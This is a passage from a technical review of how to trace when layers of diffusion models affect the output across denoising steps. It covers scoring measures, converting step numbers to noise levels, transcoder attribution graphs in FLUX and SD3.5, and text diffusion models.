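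Texture was CLIPScore's best category in the comparison with human ratings, which is some evidence that it detects at least some detail. But the textures named in prompts, such as wood or metal, usually cover a whole object, and people can recognise them in a small picture. CLIPScore could detect that a vase is metal and still miss most of what the last ten steps add.

CLIPScore may hide late effects of layers, but this is an inference. Testing it would require scoring the same step-limited restorations with both a coarse and a fine measure. Two other experiments show that the choice of measure can change the timing. In Sclocchi and colleagues' noising experiments, a classifier's early layers registered changes at low noise levels where its class scores hardly moved, and several versions of a second classifier design gave the same pattern. When Yi and colleagues removed the text from late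 steps, CLIPScore hardly changed, but the pixels still did. These results make the inference plausible, but neither experiment restored a layer, so they don't show how large the hidden effects are.

### Scoring the finished image or the estimate at each step

All the effects so far use the finished image. An experimenter can also score the picture during denoising, because every noise prediction implies an estimate of the clean image:

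x̂_0 = [x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] / √ᾱ_t

These estimates need no extra passes through the denoising network, only the decoder and the scoring model. Scoring them shows when an intervention's effect becomes visible, while scoring the finished image shows at which steps an intervention changes the outcome. The effect can become visible well after the step where the intervention works, as in WaLa, where the effective patch came a step before the runs visibly separated.

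Early estimates are also poor images. The estimate multiplies any error in the predicted noise by √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t). With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, this factor is about 10 at t = 675, 1 at t = 260 and 0.3 at t = 90. Even a perfect network would give a blurred estimate early on, because it averages the images that are still possible. If the vase could still appear on the left or the right, the estimate may contain two faint vases. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that one-step estimates are often inaccurate at high noise.

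A classifier that has seen only sharp images is likely to score blurry ones unreliably. The closest measurements come from noisy latents, which lack detail but also contain noise. In *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026), a standard classifier was right on 29.75 per cent of noisy latents, and one that took the timestep into account was right on 43.25 per cent. Some of the standard classifier's errors therefore occurred because it didn't use information that the latents contained.

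Ramos, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Early Estimation of Language to Latent Alignment in Diffusion Models*, show how much the choice of score can shift the apparent timing. They generated four images per prompt with SDXL, ranked the finished images with a question-answering score, and checked how early in generation CLIP scored the best image above the worst. Ordinary CLIP did so by latent 40, counting from the noisy end. After they retrained its image network on 50,000 noisy latents, it did so by latent 20. The generation process was the same in both cases, so someone using ordinary CLIP would have dated the appearance of the prompt's content about 20 steps too late.

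Estimates are less of a problem when a model needs only a few steps. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) found that, in runs of up to eight steps, scores of the estimates differed from scores of the actual outputs by less than the scores' standard deviation. But this is a loose standard for tracing, because a layer's effect can also be smaller than the ordinary variation between images.

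An experimenter who scores estimates should take them from the same step in the clean, corrupted and restored runs. Early estimates are blurry, so comparing an early restored estimate with the finished corrupted image would mix the layer's effect with the effect of the blur. The normalised effect is also unreliable at the earliest steps, because the clean and corrupted estimates barely differ there.

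### What other researchers need in order to compare results

A list of causal layers can't be compared with another study's list unless both used the same score and cut-off. Readers can work out most of what they need if a study reports the following:

- the raw score for every layer and set of steps, along with any cut-off and how the researchers chose it;
- the clean and corrupted scores for the same captions and seeds, so that others can calculate normalised effects;
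- the number of seeds and the spread between them, preferably as differences between runs with the same starting noise;
- the version of CLIP, the scale of the score and the exact text it compared with the image, since the whole caption and the attribute's name give different values;
- at least one other measure suited to the attribute, such as a detector for position or a pixel comparison for fine detail.

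Publishing the images would be even better. They take up little storage, and other researchers could apply a new score to an old trace without running the diffusion model again.

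## Can results be compared across samplers, few-step models and newer architectures?

The same step number corresponds to different noise levels in different models. At step 5 of 50, a simple flow-matching model has about 40 times the signal-to-noise ratio of a model that uses the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues. To compare two layer-step maps, researchers therefore have to convert the steps to noise levels first. They also have to check that both maps come from replacing the same kind of state, which is harder in newer models because text and image features mix in every layer.

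### From step numbers to noise levels

FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 are flow-matching models, which mix image and noise along a straight line. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, give the formula. With t running from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (clean), as it usually does in code, it is

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε

If the image values have a variance of 1, the signal-to-noise ratios are

Ho and colleagues: ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)

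Flow matching: ((1 − t) / t)²

Suppose both models take 50 evenly spaced steps. Under the first schedule, step 5 is t = 920 out of 1,000, where ᾱ_t and the ratio are both about 0.00019. In the flow-matching model, step 5 is t = 0.92, and the ratio is (0.08/0.92)², or about 0.0076. To convert a ratio r back to a step, one computes ᾱ_t = r/(1 + r) for the first model or t = 1/(1 + √r) for the flow-matching model, then finds the nearest step.

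Many flow-matching models space their steps unevenly. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) matched the steps of three such models by noise level. The table adds the two evenly spaced schedules and numbers all steps from 1.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Ho and colleagues' schedule, 50 steps | Even flow matching, 50 steps | FLUX.1 [dev], 50 steps | SD3.5-medium, 40 steps | FLUX.1 [schnell], 4 steps |
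|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (t = 0.75) | 27 | 13–14 | 20 | 21 | 2 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | 38 | 26 | 34 | 30 | 3 |
| 9 (t = 0.25) | 46 | 38–39 | 43 | 36 | 4 |

The first row is the noise level at which the coarse feature in the earlier two-value example became readable. One run reaches this level about a quarter of the way through, and another reaches it just past the middle. "The first half of the steps" is just as ambiguous, because it ends at a ratio of 1 in FLUX.1 [schnell], while a model with Ho and colleagues' schedule doesn't reach that ratio until step 38 of 50.

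Matching the ratios doesn't remove every difference. Biroli and colleagues found that images of the same kind separate into classes at a noisier stage when they have more pixels, so two models at the same ratio can be at different points in forming the layout. Samplers also differ in the errors they make between steps. Converting Yi and colleagues' PixArt-α runs to noise levels would show how much of the gap between DDIM and DPM-Solver comes from step spacing.

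### What happens when a model takes four steps or one

FLUX.1 [schnell] is a distilled model, trained to produce in four steps what a slower model produces in many. Going by the matched noise levels, its four steps correspond to 19, 14, 9 and 8 steps of FLUX.1 [dev], in that order. Restoring a layer at schnell's first step is therefore closer to restoring it across 19 consecutive steps of FLUX.1 [dev] than at a single step.

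The two are still not equivalent. Within the band, FLUX.1 [dev] takes its own partly finished picture as input 19 times and can correct it each time, while schnell covers the same range in one pass. If FLUX.1 [dev] settles an object's position at step 6 and its identity at step 15, both could happen in schnell's first pass, and their order might then appear across layers instead of steps. Tracing position and identity separately in both models could test this.

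A one-step model has only one timestep, so it can't show how results change between timesteps. Its clean and corrupted states differ only because of the prompt, as they do at the first step of a longer run. But its last layers must do what late steps do in other models, so a clean state from near the output can still contain most of the finished image.

Complete maps take much less computation in few-step models. FLUX.1 has 57 blocks, so restoring each block at each step takes 228 images per prompt and seed in schnell and 2,850 in FLUX.1 [dev]. With saved latents, this requires 570 sampling steps in schnell and 72,675 in FLUX.1 [dev]. Whether a map of schnell also describes FLUX.1 [dev] depends on how much distillation changed the layers' roles. Butt and colleagues' steering transferred from a one-step version of a model to a 50-step version, which is encouraging.

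### From the prompt to the picture

Mazur and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence so far on how the source of a layer's information changes between steps. They trained transcoders on FLUX.1 [schnell]. A transcoder is a wide network that learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, and it can replace that layer during an experiment. It uses only a few of its many features at a time, so each feature may represent a recognisable concept, such as "cat" or "red".

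They trained 32 transcoders, one for the image features and one for the text features in each of the first 16 blocks, each with 49,152 features. Each transcoder also receives the timestep, because the inputs to a feed-forward layer change as the noise falls. Without the timestep, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

To trace a feature, Mazur and colleagues run the model once and freeze the attention weights and the scale of the normalisation at the values they took. The rest of the computation is then linear in the active features, and the target feature's input h splits exactly into a sum:

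h − b = Σ A(source → target)

Here b contains the constant terms. The sources are earlier features, the transcoders' errors, and the original text or latent. The largest contributions form a graph for one feature in one layer at one sampling step. Mazur and colleagues built such graphs for 20 image features at each of schnell's four steps, then repeated the analysis in the other two models at matching noise levels. The table shows the average share of contributions from image features, with the remainder coming from text.

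| Noise level | FLUX.1 [schnell] | FLUX.1 [dev] | SD3.5-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 10.1% | 22.1% | 8.5% |
| t ≈ 0.75 | 71.4% | 80.4% | 31.0% |
| t ≈ 0.5 | 88.9% | 89.2% | 43.8% |
| t ≈ 0.25 | 94.6% | 93.9% | 63.9% |

In schnell, the text's share fell from 89.9 to 5.4 per cent, and the share of connections between text and image fell from 14.9 to 2.0 per cent. A low image share is unsurprising at the start, when the latent is pure noise, so the speed of the change is more informative than its direction. Most of the change happened between schnell's first two steps. FLUX.1 [dev] takes 19 steps to cover the same range, and graphs from some of those steps would show whether the change is gradual or sudden there.

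Results for the two FLUX models match closely from t ≈ 0.5 onwards. FLUX.1 [dev] starts with a higher image share mainly because six of its 20 chosen features were barely active in pure noise. Without those six, its share starts at 11.8 per cent. Mostly the same layers supply the image information in both models, which suggests that distillation left much of the model's organisation intact.

SD3.5-medium shows the same shift, but it is only about half as large. At t ≈ 0.25, 17.2 per cent of the contributions still come directly from the original text embedding, compared with about 1 per cent in the FLUX models. The targets varied widely, and only 12 of 20 ended with a smaller share of connections between text and image. The prompt may therefore matter for longer in this model, but its graphs are the least accurate of the three. When Mazur and colleagues removed single features from the real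 models, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.57 in SD3.5-medium, 0.64 in FLUX.1 [dev] and 0.69 for image features in schnell.

### Interventions that tested the graphs

The graphs describe contributions with attention held fixed, so they need separate tests. To test timing, Mazur and colleagues multiplied the activity of schnell's text features for "cat" by −30 in either the first two steps or the last two. They used 12 prompts and three seeds, and annotators judged the images without knowing which steps had been changed. The cat disappeared in 26 of 36 images after the early change and in none after the late one.

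A factor of −30 is far outside a feature's normal range. This makes the late result more convincing, because even such a large change to the text features had no visible effect on whether a cat appeared. The early result shows that changing the features can remove a cat, but a smaller change might not have done so. The test is also too coarse to distinguish whether the cat was settled at the first step or the second, because its early half ends at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.

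In one example, early suppression also removed a watercolour style, while late suppression did not. After conversion, this is compatible with the results of Tinaz and colleagues, who could change style best in the middle of the run in Stable Diffusion v1.4. If that model's schedule is close to Ho and colleagues', most of its middle stage (steps 21 to 40) falls before the ratio reaches 1, and so within schnell's first two steps.

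The other tests support the graphs' choice of features but not their timing, because they applied their changes at every step. One test used prompts such as "a white stop sign", for which the model tends to draw a red sign anyway. Suppressing one image feature for red gave the requested colour in 56.2 per cent of images. Adding three text features chosen from the graph raised this to 82.1 per cent. Adding three features that were often active with the red one instead gave 76.7 per cent. That difference isn't significant, but this choice destroyed the object more often (21.7 per cent of images, compared with 13.8).

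The graph's choice had a clearer advantage in the other models. Among images that had come out red, it produced the requested colour in 81.9 per cent for FLUX.1 [dev] and 65.7 per cent for SD3.5-medium, compared with 62.7 and 41.4 per cent for the alternative. A vision-language model, rather than people, judged these images. Mazur and colleagues tested early and late suppression of "cat" only in schnell. SD3.5-medium would be the best model for repeating that test, because its graphs suggest that suppression after t = 0.5 should still remove the cat from some images.

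### What joint attention changes

Unlike the fixed text vectors that a U-Net reads, the text in a model with joint attention changes from block to block, because each block updates both the text and the image:

(text_{l+1}, image_{l+1}) = B_l(text_l, image_l, t)

Only the text entering the first block is free of image information. In deeper blocks, the clean run's text states also contain some information from its latent. After the first sampling step, copying one of these states into the corrupted run can therefore bring part of the clean image with it.

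Chen and colleagues provide evidence that this mixing matters. They ran Stable Diffusion 3 with prompts that named an occupation alone, with a stereotypical gender or race, or with the opposite one. The text features of the occupation-only prompt soon resembled those of the stereotypical prompt. This is weak evidence by itself, because the text encoder could have produced the resemblance. But changing only the image features moved the text features towards the opposite of the stereotype.

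The text stream also restarts from the original prompt at each sampling step, so a repair to a deep text state at step 3 can reach step 4 only through the latent. A repair inside the text encoder, like those Basu and colleagues made, lasts for the whole run. Two studies could therefore both report restoring the text after making very different interventions.

### Did the studies of transformer layers use all steps?

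Chen and colleagues intervened only early in denoising, between t = 1.0 and t = 0.7. They used pairs of prompts with the same occupation but a different gender or race, generated both images from the same noise, and copied the image tokens' output at one layer from one run to the other. A layer scored highly if the patched image resembled the image from the run that supplied the output, according to LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance. The highest-scoring layers were 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1 [dev], and 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3.

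The number of steps in the window depends on the schedule, so the window isn't always the first 30 per cent of the run. With Mazur and colleagues' settings, FLUX.1 [dev] only reaches t = 0.75 at step 20 of 50, so the window would cover at least 40 per cent of the steps. Under Ho and colleagues' schedule, the same signal-to-noise ratios would cover the first 29 of 50 steps.

Chen and colleagues chose the window because earlier work suggested that high-level attributes form early. They didn't trace a later window, so we can't tell from their list of layers whether other layers become more important later in denoising. The labels "early", "middle" and "late" for their hubs refer to positions in the network, not stages of denoising.

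They then used the layers to make the model's output less stereotyped, adding a learned direction to the image features in the same window. Their fairness score is 1 when all groups appear equally often and 0 when only one appears. For gender in Stable Diffusion 3, the score rose from 0.113 to 0.597. Using random layers instead raised it to 0.430, about 65 per cent of the gain, and for race random layers gave 69 per cent of the gain. The exact layers therefore matter less than the tracing peaks might suggest. The window could matter more, but the researchers varied the layers, directions and strength, not the window.

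*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* ranks a model's blocks by attention, then gives the highest-ranked ones a neutral prompt, such as "a character" in place of "the Batman". The method specifies no window of timesteps, so the replacement apparently applies throughout denoising. In PixArt-α, replacing the prompt in four of the 28 blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80 per cent of artists, but removing Van Gogh's style took about 12 blocks.

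The attention ranking did fairly well compared with a direct search, in which the researchers tried the neutral prompt in every group of six neighbouring blocks. The best group lowered a style-similarity score by 0.081, and the six blocks chosen by attention lowered it by 0.070. Attention can thus identify useful blocks for interventions over the whole run, but this comparison doesn't test whether it identifies the right steps.

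| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Steps | What a strong effect shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Image tokens at one layer, copied from another run | t = 1.0 to 0.7 | The layer's early states can bring in the other attribute |
| *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* | The text that selected blocks receive | Apparently all | The blocks need the named concept at some point |
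| Mazur and colleagues, "cat" test | Selected text features | First or last two of four | The features matter in that half |

The first two experiments could produce different lists of layers for the same model without contradicting each other. An experimenter could compare them properly by giving the selected blocks a neutral prompt only between t = 1.0 and t = 0.7, and then only after t = 0.7.

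### Diffusion models that write text

In diffusion models that generate text, a step may not have a single noise level. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes the usual masked version, in which t is the probability that a token is hidden, so about 70 per cent of tokens remain visible at t = 0.3. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, starts from random tokens, and at each step it keeps those predicted with high confidence and randomises the rest again. One token can be settled while its neighbour is still noise, so a causal-tracing map would need to include token positions as well as layers and steps.

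Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, list activation patching across denoising steps as an open problem and ask whether some components specialise in early steps and others in late ones. No follow-up seems to have done this patching as of October 2026.

Engels and colleagues applied their interventions at every step. Between steps, the model passes on its current tokens and, for each position, an average of token embeddings weighted by their predicted probabilities. Benchmark performance held up when they limited this average to tokens with a probability of at least 3 per cent. This shows that the model can do without most of the extra information, but not whether it needs the rest early or late.

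One example from Engels and colleagues would suit a step-limited patch. They asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, writing "Gold" for any final digit 3. In successful runs, the model first wrote 3, filled in the later terms, and then replaced the 3 with "Gold". They infer from the order of these predictions that the model needed the temporary 3 to compute the later terms. An experimenter could test this by replacing the 3 with another digit at one step, in both the tokens and the averaged embeddings, and checking whether the later terms change.

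Such a test needs a fixed number of steps. DiffusionGemma normally stops when its predictions settle, typically after 12 to 16 of a possible 48 steps, so the clean and corrupted runs may have different lengths. Both runs must also use the same random draws, since the model samples new tokens throughout.
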